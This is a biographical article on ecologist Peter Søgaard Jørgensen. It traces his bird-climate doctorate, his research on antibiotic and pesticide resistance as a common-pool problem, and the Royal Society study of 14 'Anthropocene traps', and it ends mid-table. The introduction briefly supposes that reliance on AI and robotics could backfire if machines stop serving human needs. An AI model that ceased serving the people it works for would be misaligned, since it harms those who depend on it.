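# Peter Søgaard Jørgensen: a research career from bird ecology to the Anthropocene traps

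## Training in ecology and the doctorate on birds and climate change, to 2014

Peter Søgaard Jørgensen is an ecologist and evolutionary biologist who became a sustainability scientist in Stockholm. He first studied birds and climate change, then antibiotic and pesticide resistance, and now studies how industrial societies create crises that they struggle to escape. Readers outside ecology know him mainly for *Evolution of the polycrisis*, published online in 2023, in which Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) named 14 "Anthropocene traps". One is reliance on AI and robotics, which could backfire if the machines stop serving human needs. He published his earlier papers under the surname Jørgensen and his later ones under Søgaard Jørgensen.

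The Anthropocene is the present period, in which human activity is a dominant force of change on Earth. In *Evolution and sustainability*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024) attribute that change to globally connected industrialized societies in particular. Macroecology, the field of his doctorate, is the study of ecological patterns over large areas, many species and long periods. Experiments are rarely possible at that scale, so macroecologists compare many populations that have lived through different conditions and try to work out which condition made the difference.

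An organism is in an evolutionary trap when it prefers a behaviour that now lowers its survival or reproduction, usually because its environment has changed. Seabirds eat floating plastic because its cues are like those of plankton, and artificial lights lure insects in a similar way. Biologists have used the term almost exclusively for non-human species, and the 2023 study extended it to human societies. A polycrisis is a group of global crises that interact and worsen one another. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) quotes a definition that requires "causal entanglement" of the crises, so a war and a failed harvest in the same year count only if one contributes to the other.

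### Copenhagen, California and a network of young ecologists

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's staff profile *Peter Søgaard Jørgensen* (2017), he received his PhD in ecology and evolutionary biology from the University of Copenhagen in 2014, and spent two years of the doctorate at the University of California, in Davis and Berkeley. In Copenhagen he was based at the Center for Macroecology, Evolution and Climate. *Peter Søgaard Jørgensen*, a profile on the website of Future Earth, an international network for sustainability research, also lists a master's degree but does not give the subject or university.

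As a doctoral student he helped found the International Network of Next-Generation Ecologists (INNGE). At a 2009 congress in Brisbane, young ecologists had called for an international body of their own. He was the first of eight authors on the article that introduced the network, published in the bulletin of the International Association for Ecology (INTECOL, 2011). The plan was for a web-based community where early-career researchers could find jobs, grants and collaborators abroad, and where national ecological societies could learn what the others were doing. He told University Post, in *Ecologists' network to boost careers*, that ecologists had to build on collective resources "not just on national, but also on a global scale".

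When the 2011 article appeared, the working group represented three continents. Jørgensen and co-authors (2015) counted 20 member institutions on six continents. A later profile, Conservation Careers' *Introducing the International Network of Next-Generation Ecologists*, gives 24 institutions with some 20,000 members, and about 2,000 ecologists who took part online. The online figure is the better measure of the network, since a person could belong to a member society without using INNGE. The network's activities included surveys of working conditions, workshops at congresses, a site that collected posts from more than 100 ecology blogs, and support for a New Zealand journal's scheme to mentor new peer reviewers. Søgaard Jørgensen chaired the network for a time.

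### The thesis

His thesis, *Macroecology of environmental change response* (2014), has eight chapters and two appendices. Chapters III to VI use data from the breeding bird surveys of Europe and North America, two of the most comprehensive wildlife monitoring programmes. The other chapters cover methods, other animals and, at the end, practical use.

The first two chapters deal with method. Chapter I presents a framework for combining different ways of measuring how species respond to a changing environment, taking explicit account of the weaknesses of each. Chapter II examines one such method. Geneticists can estimate a wild population's past size from its members' DNA, but they often do not know how accurate the estimate is. Jørgensen compared such estimates with historical records and found that the accuracy of the estimates depended on how large the population change was and when it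 happened, as theory predicts. Genetics can therefore help to document severe declines that happened before population records began.

The bird chapters follow populations from 1980 onwards. Chapter IV covers birds that breed in Europe or North America and migrate to the tropics, many of which have declined since the middle of the 20th century. Rainfall and plant growth in the tropics had recently increased, and Jørgensen examined whether this "re-greening" had helped the birds recover. From one year to the next, greener conditions raised the numbers of migrants that use strongly seasonal habitats by improving both survival and reproduction. Migrants in more stable habitats responded less, and mainly through reproduction. Over decades, migrants that use tropical areas close to their breeding grounds had partly recovered, but those that travel further did not respond to long-term re-greening,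 and many were still declining.

Chapter V tests for a shift of species towards the poles, one of the most widely reported effects of climate change. Jørgensen found this shift in three of the four regions examined. Populations nearer the equator also had the least stable dynamics.

The most striking result of the thesis, in Chapter VI, is that the breeding bird communities of both continents had become less stable over about 30 years. Until then, most evidence that warming could destabilise nature had come from large geophysical systems, such as ice sheets or ocean currents, or from single local ecosystems. A loss of stability in bird communities across two continents would be a different kind of evidence. The link to climate is less certain than the loss of stability itself, which coincided with pronounced warming but also with changes in farming, hunting and land use. Jørgensen therefore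 left the connection with warming for further investigation.

Chapter VII is about moths and beetles rather than birds. Jørgensen found that warm-adapted and cold-adapted insects were changing the timing of their seasonal activity in different ways. This may let the two groups keep sharing a habitat as the climate warms, instead of the warm-adapted insects pushing out the cold-adapted ones, and so reduce local extinctions.

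### Separating climate from farming

Chapter VI leaves open how to tell one cause from another when many things change at once. Chapter III and the corresponding journal paper address this problem. In *Continent-scale global change attribution in European birds*, Jørgensen, Böhning-Gaese and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 800 population time series from 18 countries. The data covered 51 species, counted by around 50,000 volunteers between 1990 and 2008, according to *European birdwatchers unravel how birds respond to climate change*, a University of Copenhagen press release from the paper's online publication in 2015. All the species use farmland, so both a warmer climate and more intensive agriculture had affected them.

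Ecologists usually analyse such data by comparing species with different attributes. If birds with southern ranges increase over twenty years and birds with northern ranges decline, warming is the obvious explanation, but attributes don't measure the environment, and anything else that favoured southern species in those decades would leave the same pattern. The cause is clearer in a single extreme event, such as the European heatwave of 2003, but one summer may not be representative.

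Jørgensen explained how the team got around this problem in an article for the blog of the British Ornithologists' Union (BOU). They first tested whether the northward shift still appeared in the long-term trends after accounting for other known patterns, including the declines of farmland specialists and long-distance migrants, and found that it did. They then related year-to-year changes in bird numbers to the winter, spring and summer weather of the same period. Farming practice and most other conditions barely change in a year, but the weather changes a lot. If southern species repeatedly gain on northern ones after warm years over two decades, agriculture is a poor explanation.

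That is what the counts showed. After warm winters, or after an early start to the growing season, species from warmer climates increased relative to species from colder ones. The season that mattered depended on how far a bird migrates:

- Residents, which winter in the country where they breed, increased after warmer winters. The short-toed treecreeper and the collared dove gained, while the house sparrow and the carrion crow, which are adapted to colder regions, became relatively less abundant.
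- Short-distance migrants, which winter elsewhere in Europe, increased after an early spring. The goldfinch and the woodlark benefited; the meadow pipit and the redpoll lost ground.
- Long-distance migrants, which winter in Africa, generally increased after warmer summers in Europe. The northern wheatear and the common redstart are examples.

The three groups also breed in this order. Birds did best when warmth or plant growth came early in their own breeding season or at its peak, and the effects were largest in the cooler parts of each species' climatic range. Predicting which birds Europe will have therefore requires knowing which seasons will warm, as well as the average warming. Jørgensen pointed out that climate modellers were still debating the seasonal pattern at the local level.

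Results for long-distance migrants were harder to interpret because these birds are exposed to climate change on two continents. Several species did better when vegetation in their African wintering areas was greener, especially in central and eastern regions north of the Congo rainforest. Long-distance migrants had declined most in countries with high cereal yields, which the team used as a measure of intensive agriculture. Jørgensen read this as a possible sign that the birds can cope with a changing climate only where enough good breeding habitat remains, and argued for protecting them first in the most intensively farmed countries.

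The paper makes a stronger case for climate as a cause than yearly responses or long-term trends could alone, but the link between the two remains uncertain. A population that grows after one mild winter may shrink the next year if food or nest sites run short, so yearly responses need not add up to a trend over decades. Agreement between the two time scales makes it more likely that they do. Gaüzère, Violle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Macroecology and Temporal Dynamics to Better Attribute Global Change Impacts*, were still working on how to attribute biodiversity changes to their causes.

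### From explaining change to managing it

Chapter VIII moves from bird surveys to a review, across several disciplines, of how biological knowledge could help with problems of food production, health and environmental protection. Jørgensen traced these problems to the decline of species that people depend on and the rapid evolution of species that people regard as pests and pathogens.

*Applying evolutionary biology to address global challenges*, a review in *Science* by Carroll, Jørgensen and colleagues (2014), is organised around the same two problems. Scott Carroll, an entomologist at UC Davis, and Jørgensen contributed equally and were the first two of nine authors. The chapter was very probably an earlier version of the article, since the two share a subject, structure and year, but the thesis abstract does not mention the article.

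Some organisms evolve too quickly for people to control them easily. Farmers have relied heavily on the herbicide glyphosate, particularly on crops engineered to tolerate it, and since 1996 resistance had evolved in 24 weed species in 18 countries. Each spraying kills the susceptible plants, while the rare resistant ones survive. Carroll and Jørgensen propose managing this selection as well as the pest. Their best example is Bt crops, which are engineered to produce insecticidal proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Regulators in the United States and many other countries required farmers to plant "refuges" of ordinary crops near the Bt fields. Susceptible insects survive there in large numbers, so a rare resistant insect from the Bt field will most likely mate with a susceptible one. If resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the gene to survive,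 their offspring die on the Bt crop.

Refuges can work because, when the resistance gene is rare, most insects that carry it have only one copy and remain vulnerable. If one gene copy in a thousand confers resistance and mating is random, about two insects in a thousand carry one copy, and only one in a million carries two. The refuge keeps the gene mostly in insects with one copy. More than a decade of monitoring confirmed that refuges delay resistance, particularly where it is recessive.

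Other organisms, such as trees, adapt too slowly. Canada replants 400,000 hectares of production forest a year, and foresters have traditionally used local seed, reasonably assuming that local trees suit local conditions. But a tree planted now will stand for decades in a climate its ancestors never experienced. Carroll and colleagues discuss bringing in seed from populations that already tolerate more heat, drought or pests, or mixing seed from several places so that at least some of the trees will suit the new conditions. Results from the restoration of wild plants suggested that local stock is not always best, but the comparison still had to be made for forestry.

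Resistant weeds and struggling forests can be seen as one problem, because both depend on how strong selection is relative to a population's capacity to adapt. Managers can try to change either factor, with the aim of slowing adaptation in pests and helping it in trees. The authors applied the same reasoning to people, whose bodies evolved under other diets and levels of activity. They counted obesity and type 2 diabetes among the results of this mismatch, a concept closely related to the evolutionary trap.

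The incentives were harder to manage than the biology. A farmer who plants a refuge accepts some pest damage now so that all farmers can keep an effective crop later, and Carroll and colleagues thought such conflicts between private and public interest "may be the rule rather than the exception". They reported that in five midwestern states, farmers who planted only non-Bt corn received nearly two-thirds of the estimated $6.8 billion in benefits from Bt corn between 1996 and 2009, partly because their seed was cheaper and partly because their neighbours' Bt fields had suppressed the main pest across the region. They suspected that this success was one reason fewer and fewer farmers complied with the refuge rule.

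In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's interview *Understanding the evolution of the Anthropocene* (2021), Søgaard Jørgensen said he had learned from the review that traditional evolutionary biology cannot provide useful solutions alone, because it ignores the "complex social realities" in which people have to apply them. The 2014 text is more hopeful. In it, he and his co-authors compared applied evolutionary biology with engineering and expected it to grow into a unified discipline. They recommended taxes, subsidies, regulation and tradable property rights to reconcile farmers' interests with the public's, but only in a few lines of an article mostly about genes, drugs and habitats.

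## Antibiotic and pesticide resistance: the Stockholm research from 2015

Søgaard Jørgensen began studying the social side of antibiotic and pesticide resistance in Stockholm. By October 2015 he was a postdoctoral researcher in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' programme on Global Economic Dynamics and the Biosphere (GEDB), in which economists and natural scientists study how trade, finance and large companies affect the living world.

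### Two institutions with shared staff

GEDB began in May 2013 with money from the Erling-Persson Foundation. GEDB's progress report for 2013 to 2015 lists three themes: the economy as a whole, trade in marine resources, and financial markets. None concerned human health, but global health is now one of the programme's two main themes, and Søgaard Jørgensen leads it.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre is a joint initiative of Stockholm University and the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, which also belongs to the Academy. Johan Rockström and Carl Folke founded it in 2007, according to the Centre's *Roots of resilience*. Its researchers study people and the ecosystems they depend on as interacting parts of one social-ecological system. They are especially interested in resilience, the capacity of such a system to cope with a disturbance, adapt to it or change into something else.

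The two organisations share many people. The Centre's page *The Global Economic Dynamics and the Biosphere programme (GEDB)* (2016) lists five of its staff who also worked for GEDB, among them Folke and the seafood researcher Max Troell. Søgaard Jørgensen soon worked for both as well. In February 2017 the antibiotic-resistance network ReAct, in *New collaboration on strategies for tackling antibiotic resistance*, described him as a GEDB researcher and a junior research leader at the Centre. A staff profile from 2023 or earlier lists him as deputy director of GEDB and leader of the Centre's theme on Anthropocene dynamics. His title at GEDB is now deputy executive director.

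His first subject there was the use of natural resources by national economies. The World Economic Forum's profile of him calls the trends he was looking for "macroecological", and the approach resembles his thesis, with countries in place of bird populations. He continued this work, and an older profile at the Centre mentions studies of consumption footprints, which count the resources behind everything a country consumes, and of decoupling, or whether an economy can grow without using more resources. From 2016, however, his main subject was resistance.

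### Why susceptible organisms are valuable

Søgaard Jørgensen refers to antibiotics and pesticides together as biocides, meaning substances used to kill unwanted organisms. Suppose a million bacteria live in a patient's gut and 1,000 of them carry a gene that protects them from an antibiotic. A course of the drug kills 99% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones, leaving 9,990 susceptible and 1,000 resistant. If both kinds then multiply equally fast until there are a million again, the resistant share rises from 0.1% to 9%. A second course raises it to 91%. A third would kill only about 9% of the bacteria, compared with almost 99% for the first.

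As resistance to an antibiotic spreads, susceptible organisms become scarce while the drug stays chemically the same. Søgaard Jørgensen, Aktipis and colleagues (2018) build their argument on this point in *Antibiotic and pesticide susceptibility and the Anthropocene operating space*. Describing the problem as a loss of susceptible organisms suggests a possible remedy, which is to help them recover. People usually say instead that the antibiotic has lost its effectiveness, which makes a new antibiotic seem the obvious remedy.

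Susceptible bacteria can be slow to recover. In the example, each course multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by 100, so two courses multiply it by 10,000. If susceptible bacteria have a 10% advantage per generation when no drug is present, they need about 97 generations to restore the original ratio. With a 1% advantage they need more than 900 generations, and with no advantage the ratio does not change. Real resistance genes only sometimes slow their carriers down, and how far susceptible organisms can recover after long exposure is still an important open question.

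Besides taking up space, susceptible organisms can suppress harmful ones. Harmless gut bacteria hold back invaders by attacking them directly, making the gut less hospitable to them and triggering the body's immune responses. A few courses of antibiotics can disrupt these defences for two to four years. The best-documented result is infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, which infected around 450,000 people a year in the United States and killed 30,000. Farmers saw the same effect in Arizona cotton, where whitefly was a serious pest while growers sprayed broad-spectrum insecticides that also killed its natural enemies. After the mid-1990s growers switched to more selective products, the predators survived, and growers needed less insecticide.

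For these reasons, the 2018 paper classes biocide susceptibility as an ecosystem service, a benefit that people derive from nature, like pollination. It is unusual because people deplete it by causing organisms to evolve resistance, rather than by removing it as they do when they cut down a forest. Only people who can get an antibiotic or pesticide, which often means those who can pay, benefit from it.

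The case for treating antibiotic and pesticide resistance as one problem is that selection works the same way in a gut and in a field, and that people have mostly responded to both with new products. One difference is that bacteria can pass resistance genes between species, including from harmless bacteria to dangerous ones, which is much less common in insects and weeds.

Pesticides may also contribute directly to antibiotic resistance. *Agrichemicals and antibiotics in combination increase antibiotic resistance evolution* (2018) found that bacteria exposed to herbicides and antibiotics together in the laboratory evolved antibiotic resistance faster. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Agricultural Pesticide Exposure and Antimicrobial Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2026), an analysis of 28 European countries, found no statistically significant effect of pesticide consumption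 on resistance to three important groups of antibiotics. Søgaard Jørgensen's argument does not depend on such a link, since it concerns a shared mechanism and shared incentives. But if the link is real, cutting antibiotic use alone will reduce resistance less than expected.

### Living with Resistance and the appeal to the United Nations

Most of this thinking came out of the Living with Resistance project, which Søgaard Jørgensen led with Scott Carroll, his co-author on the 2014 *Science* review. Its host was the National Socio-Environmental Synthesis Center (SESYNC) at the University of Maryland, which brings researchers together to combine existing findings. According to SESYNC's *Living with Resistance* (2016), the plan was to join the review's framework for applied evolutionary biology to the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries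 and forests. The review had covered this kind of management in a few lines.

The group met four times in 2016 and 2017. At the first meeting, in April 2016, Søgaard Jørgensen led the discussion of antibiotics and Carroll led the one on insects, according to a 2016 account by the Center for Disease Dynamics, Economics & Policy. The participants included entomologists, economists, psychologists, doctors and a scientist from the pesticide and seed company Dow AgroSciences. The epidemiologist Eili Klein explained the project's name by saying that bacterial resistance is older than medical antibiotics, that nobody can eradicate it, and that "we must learn to live with resistance".

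The project's first publication, *Use antimicrobials wisely* (Jørgensen, Wernli and colleagues, 2016), was an appeal in *Nature* timed for a United Nations meeting of heads of state on 21 September 2016. It describes the world's susceptible microbes as a common-pool resource, open to all and depleted by use. The patient or farmer who uses an antibiotic gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the loss of susceptibility, so no person or country has enough reason to limit antibiotic use. In SESYNC's *Addressing Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), Søgaard Jørgensen compared the way antibiotics deplete susceptible microbes to the way CFC gases deplete the ozone layer.

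Didier Wernli, a global health researcher in Geneva, brought knowledge of how governments had organised against HIV, Ebola and influenza, and the proposals borrow heavily from existing agreements:

- Countries would submit voluntary but monitored targets, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, with sanctions for shortfalls as a possible later step. One measure could be the yearly consumption of antibiotics per person.
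- An international code would restrict the promotion of antibiotics, on the model of the 1981 code on breast-milk substitutes. Drug companies had spent $1.6 billion on promoting antibiotics in the United States in 1998.
- The UN's health and food agencies already worked on resistance with the World Organisation for Animal Health, a separate body. They would extend this collaboration to trade, development and the environment, with UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV, as a model.
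- Much larger education campaigns would teach people when antibiotics work. In a 2015 survey of 12 countries, 64% of the public thought that they work against colds and influenza.

Farming was a large part of the problem. Livestock received 70–80% of antimicrobials used in the United States, mostly to speed growth or prevent disease rather than treat it.

The common-pool idea has become a standard way to describe antibiotic resistance. *A Pandemic Instrument Can Start Turning Collective Problems into Collective Solutions* uses the idea but warns that it can reduce a many-sided problem to conserving one resource, "antimicrobial effectiveness". Søgaard Jørgensen's group had already objected to that term in 2018, arguing that it draws attention away from living communities and narrows the range of solutions. Their own proposals also went beyond conservation. The warning still partly applies,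 because conserving the pool does not solve the problem of a patient who cannot get an antibiotic at all.

### The 2018 assessment

The project's most ambitious paper appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2018. Besides the argument about ecosystem services, it contains a first attempt to judge how close the world is to losing the use of its biocides. The method comes from the planetary boundaries framework, which Rockström and colleagues published in 2009. They identified nine environmental processes, such as climate change and biodiversity loss, and proposed limits beyond which the risk of large and possibly irreversible change increases.

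Søgaard Jørgensen and his co-authors kept the zones of rising risk and the idea of a tipping point, but applied them to the susceptibility of microbes, insects and weeds to biocides, which the original framework leaves out. Its nine boundaries describe the conditions of the Holocene, the period before the Anthropocene, in which farming and cities developed. People have depended on this susceptibility only since around the middle of the 20th century, when they began to use biocides on a large scale, so the researchers call their version an "Anthropocene operating space".

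They measured each group of organisms by how susceptible it still was, not by how much biocide people used on it, because the same amount of use can produce different levels of resistance depending on what came before. The zones are as follows:

- **Safe:** there is no relevant resistance, or resistance to a single biocide is rare and many others are available.
- **Uncertain:** organisms resist several biocides and users must turn to less desirable ones, or resistance to a single biocide is common and few alternatives remain.
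- **Surpassed:** organisms resist all relevant biocides, which is known as pan-resistance. For crops engineered around one herbicide or one group of toxins, common resistance to that product is enough.

The assessment covered six variables. Gram-negative and Gram-positive bacteria were separate variables because their cell walls differ, which affects how easily drugs can harm them. None of the six was in the safe zone.

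| Variable | Zone in 2018 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli* and *Salmonella* | Surpassed worldwide | Some strains resist every available antibiotic |
| Gram-positive bacteria, such as *Staphylococcus aureus* | Uncertain | Multiple resistance is a growing concern, but new drugs exist and several countries have reduced some resistant infections |
| Insecticides in general | Uncertain | Multiple resistance is rising in pests such as the diamondback moth |
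| Herbicides in general | Uncertain | Multiple resistance is rising in weeds |
| Bt crops, which produce their own insecticide | Surpassed in some regions | Pests in the US Midwest and India resist the toxins available there |
| Herbicide-resistant crops | Surpassed in some regions | Weeds resistant to glyphosate are spreading |

The regional category reflects how resistance spreads. Resistance genes in bacteria move around the world with people, animals and food, so the authors judged bacteria globally. Insects and weeds differ more from place to place, and a product can stop working in one farming region while it still works elsewhere.

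In 2015 a hospital in Nevada recorded a Gram-negative infection that resisted all 26 available antibiotics. In a survey of 1,300 infectious disease specialists, mainly in North America, over 60% reported having encountered pan-resistant infections. The assessment places bacteria in the surpassed zone once pan-resistance has appeared, whereas in engineered crops the resistance has to be common. For Gram-negative bacteria, "surpassed" therefore means that untreatable infections exist and will probably not go away, not that most infections are untreatable.

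That last claim is the most important, because a tipping point matters only if going back is hard. The main example is a type of *Salmonella* in Quebec. Early in this century, chicken hatcheries there voluntarily stopped using an important group of antibiotics, and resistance fell sharply in patients and in shop-bought chicken. It later rose again and spread through other regions and other farm animals, through many additional genes. The authors conclude that lower use could once have solved the problem, but that it had since become intractable. The example also shows that early action works, at least for a time. In the Centre's *Gambling with antibiotics and pesticides* (2018), Søgaard Jørgensen said only that established resistance is unlikely to "completely disappear", which is a weaker claim than that it cannot be reduced.

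Researchers can at present measure such thresholds only roughly. The criteria use words like "common" and "few" without numbers, and five of the authors made the assessment from published evidence. According to the paper, the data are also limited. Figures on antibiotic use usually cover a whole country, while figures on resistance often come from hospitals, where resistance behaves differently. The global databases on pesticide resistance list individual cases, and only a few countries systematically monitor the level of resistance. The six ratings are best taken as expert judgements about the direction of change, unlike a climate boundary, which scientists can express as a concentration of carbon dioxide.

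Alison Mather, an outside scientist at the Quadram Institute in Britain, welcomed the attention to susceptibility. She told the news site SciDev.Net (*Antibiotics resistance breaks global boundaries*, 2018) that resistance and susceptibility are "two sides of the same coin" and that the interactions between the organisms are complex.

### From a "pro-microbial planet" to coevolutionary governance

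If susceptible organisms are a benefit, a war on microbes is a mistake. Søgaard Jørgensen, Wernli and colleagues (2017), in *Changing Antibiotic Resistance*, had already proposed a "transformation to a pro-microbial planet", in which people look after the world's microbes as they might look after a forest and rely less on new drugs. Citizens would help monitor the microbes in their own bodies and surroundings, consumers would jointly put pressure on producers, and permanent international institutions would coordinate the effort. Folke, a co-author, contributed the theory of how social-ecological systems change. The proposal is more a direction than a plan, and it is hard to say what most people would do differently day to day.

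The project's work on Bt crops is more concrete. In *Governing evolution*, Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019) compared how Australia, Brazil, India and the United States try to keep insects susceptible. Management worked best where regulators and growers shared an understanding of the risk, monitored both compliance and resistance, and could respond quickly when resistance appeared. Mandatory rules and direct contact between growers and risk assessors also seemed to help. Four countries are too few to determine how much each factor matters.

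Yves Carrière, an entomologist at the University of Arizona, was the project's main expert on Bt crops. One co-author of the comparison worked for Corteva Agriscience, which sells Bt crops. The 2018 paper discloses that DowDuPont and Monsanto had funded other work by Carrière, but not that paper.

Crop rotation is one alternative to new products. The western corn rootworm had evolved resistance to Bt corn despite the refuges of ordinary plants described in the 2014 review. Carrière and colleagues (2020), in *Crop rotation mitigates impacts of corn rootworm resistance to transgenic Bt corn*, studied severely damaged fields in Illinois, Iowa and Minnesota. From 2011 to 2013 there were on average 29 such fields a year per million acres of one type of Bt corn, at a cost of $163 to $227 per damaged acre. Over the next three years the frequency fell by 92%, to between two and three fields per million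 acres. Damage was less frequent where farmers rotated corn with soybeans. The data are observational, and the choice of Bt variety may also have contributed, but the result suggests that rotation can control the rootworm after Bt corn has begun to fail.

Søgaard Jørgensen, Folke and colleagues generalised from such cases in *Coevolutionary Governance of Antibiotic and Pesticide Resistance* (2020). The paper starts from the observation that people and pests change in response to each other. A farmer sprays, the weeds evolve, and the farmer sprays something else. Coevolutionary governance means rules and practices designed to change as the organisms they manage evolve in response. However well a fixed rule works at first, the pests will eventually differ from those it was designed for.

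They set three priorities, which the Centre's *Three things needed to curb antibiotic and pesticide resistance* (2020) illustrates. First, new norms can lower use. For example, doctors prescribe substantially fewer antibiotics when they get feedback from colleagues and authorities. Second, more varied practices can weaken selection, because an organism adapts less easily to any one kind of control when it faces several. Past practices can add variety, as when researchers found the malaria drug artemisinin through traditional Chinese medicine. Third, collective institutions can coordinate neighbouring farms or countries, because resistant organisms cross boundaries. China, for example, has successfully trained smallholder farmers on a large scale.

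The authors favour measures that bring other benefits, such as sanitation, which prevents infections and so reduces the need for antibiotics. They also favour strong health systems, because the aim cannot simply be less use everywhere. *Social science contributions to the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025) cites an estimate that 5.7 million people die every year because of poor access to antimicrobials. This figure excludes deaths from resistance itself, which Søgaard Jørgensen and Wernli put at hundreds of thousands a year in 2017. Poor access also helps resistance to spread.

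### AMResilience

From May 2018 to April 2021, Søgaard Jørgensen coordinated AMResilience, a project on which measures against antimicrobial resistance will work in individual countries. The Joint Programming Initiative on Antimicrobial Resistance (JPIAMR), an international funding partnership, awarded the project €904,303, according to JPIAMR's project page. Shannon Majowicz led the partner team at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Wernli led the one in Geneva.

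Lambraki, Majowicz and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Building Social-Ecological System Resilience to Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance*. Because resilience is hard to measure directly, they treated each attempt to reduce antibiotic use or resistance as a test of the surrounding society's resilience. They distinguished three abilities: keeping resistance low, bringing it back down after an outbreak, and changing the system altogether, for example by moving to a mostly vegetarian diet so that farms need fewer antibiotics. A weakness of the approach is that a measure may fail because it was badly designed, rather than because the society lacks resilience.

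The team found 669 interventions in the scientific literature and invited 891 people to report more interventions in a survey. In workshops, experts and people from the food sector drew diagrams of the causes of resistance in Europe and Southeast Asia, with arrows showing how the factors influence one another. The researchers planned to add numbers to these diagrams and then simulate how selected interventions would perform in different futures.

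The project led to at least 15 papers, including an analysis of 42 interventions against *E. coli*, a comparison of what makes interventions succeed in richer and poorer countries, and scenarios for Sweden in 2050. The monitoring gaps that had limited the 2018 assessment were an obstacle here too, and one of the papers, *Is scientific evidence enough?* (2023), is about using expert opinion to fill them.

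## From resistance to the Anthropocene traps, 2019 to 2023

Antibiotic and pesticide resistance are two cases in which people have unintentionally changed how other species evolve. While AMResilience was still running, Søgaard Jørgensen began to write about this general problem, and then about whether human practices and technologies can themselves evolve in ways that harm people.

### Two papers from 2019

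In *Evolution in the Anthropocene*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Folke and Carroll (2019) reviewed how evolutionary biology can inform policy. They named five challenges: evolutionary feedbacks, maintaining resilience, alleviating constraints, coevolutionary disruption and biotechnology. These apply to farming, health, conservation and environmental management.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Evolutionary biology for the human age* (2019) explains that people control the evolution of other species to different degrees. They choose the dominant species in fields and city parks. On pasture, they choose the grazing animals, which shape 25–34% of the planet. In the oceans, they influence evolution mainly through what they catch. Søgaard Jørgensen described the result as "a myriad of unplanned evolutionary experiments".

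He and his co-authors wanted decision-makers to plan for evolution from the start. A farmer who expects pests to evolve resistance can, from the first season, rely less on pesticides and more on the pests' natural enemies, an approach called integrated pest management. The researchers called for similar foresight with gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, and with other powerful new biotechnologies.

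Much of this was already in the 2014 *Science* review. The larger change was the attention to cultural evolution, the change over time in socially transmitted ideas, practices, institutions and technologies. The authors traced the rapid evolution of pesticide resistance partly to farmers learning from one another to rely too heavily on pesticides. A policy that deals only with the resistance genes spreading among pests will probably fail, because this habit is also spreading among farmers. They also called for a theory of evolution in the Anthropocene that treats people as both a cause of evolution and a species affected by it.

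The other paper, *Anatomy and resilience of the global production ecosystem* (Nyström, Jouffray and colleagues, 2019), treats the world's farms, planted forests and fisheries as one connected system that produces food, fibre and fuel. This system produces large and predictable harvests in the short term but creates new risks in the longer term. Magnus Nyström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre led the work, and Søgaard Jørgensen was the fifth of nine authors.

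One reason is that the system depends on few species. Pigs and chickens provide 74% of the world's meat, and 30 species provide more than 80% of farmed fish and shellfish, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *An altered planetary anatomy* (2019). Another reason is that its parts depend on each other. Fish farms increasingly use feed made from crops, so a drought can reduce the supply of seafood.

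Nyström and his co-authors recommended redirecting finance, making supply chains traceable and working with the few large companies that dominate each sector. They gave the example of SeaBOS, in which researchers from the Centre work with ten of the largest seafood companies. Four years later, the simplification of production became the first of the 14 Anthropocene traps.

### The Royal Society theme issue

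The traps study was one of 18 contributions to a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. Søgaard Jørgensen edited the issue with Timothy Waring, of the University of Maine's School of Economics, and Vanessa Weinberger, of Universidad Mayor in Chile. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues wanted to explain how human societies became a major force of global change, and what could lead them to sustainability.

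The contributors disagreed about how hard that will be. Waring and two co-authors argued that competition between groups had driven the growth of human cooperation, because more cooperative groups outcompeted others and their practices spread. Humanity as a whole has no rival group, so this process does little to favour the global cooperation needed to address climate change. The editors call this the "one planet problem" and describe it as controversial.

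Erle Ellis was more hopeful. He argued that many past societies had come through unprecedented social and ecological challenges by transforming themselves, and that today's societies are even more capable. In his view, it remains uncertain whether enough people will recognise those capabilities and demand their use.

Several contributors emphasised that people can also steer cultural change deliberately. Evolutionary biologists and sustainability researchers often use the same words for different things. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social ecological systems research*, by Thomas Currie, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and co-authors including Søgaard Jørgensen, sets out how the two fields' terms correspond. In their introduction to the issue, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledged that much of the work consisted of relatively simple mathematical models, and listed stronger empirical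 analysis among the first priorities.

### How the group identified the traps

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues used human well-being as their measure instead of survival and reproduction, which are too narrow because people also care how well they live. Eating too much sugar where it is plentiful is a trap for an individual, but an Anthropocene trap must operate across at least several continents.

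The study grew out of three years of work in the Centre's Anthropocene dynamics theme. The exercises ran from 2020 to 2022:

1. A questionnaire asked the Centre's employees which processes drive the Anthropocene. The 28 respondents suggested 61.
2. Four seminars with 12 speakers introduced the participants to evolutionary theory, which some of them knew little about. The outside speakers included the Earth system scientist Timothy Lenton and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson.
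3. A focus group of 10 proposed traps in writing. Eight of them sorted and merged the proposals at a half-day workshop. A second workshop, with 14 participants, settled the criteria and the final list. Some of the 14 had proposed no traps and came to scrutinise those of others.

The group agreed on three criteria for an Anthropocene trap. The process must have begun as something useful. It must show signs of harming human well-being globally, or researchers must have hypothesised that it will. It must also have a mechanism that, once active, makes the harm harder to escape. The second criterion allows for traps that have not yet done much damage, which matters for AI.

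Søgaard Jørgensen then rated each trap with Raf Jansen and Daniel Avila Ortega, both of GEDB, using data, published research and their own judgement. They placed each one in one of four phases: initiation, when a new practice begins; scaling, when it spreads worldwide; masking, when the signs of harm stay hidden; and trapping, when it becomes very hard to reverse. Because many traps are broad, they assessed each through a narrower indicator.

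| Group | Trap | Indicator | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Simplification: specialised systems are vulnerable to shocks | Production ecosystems | 4 | Growing |
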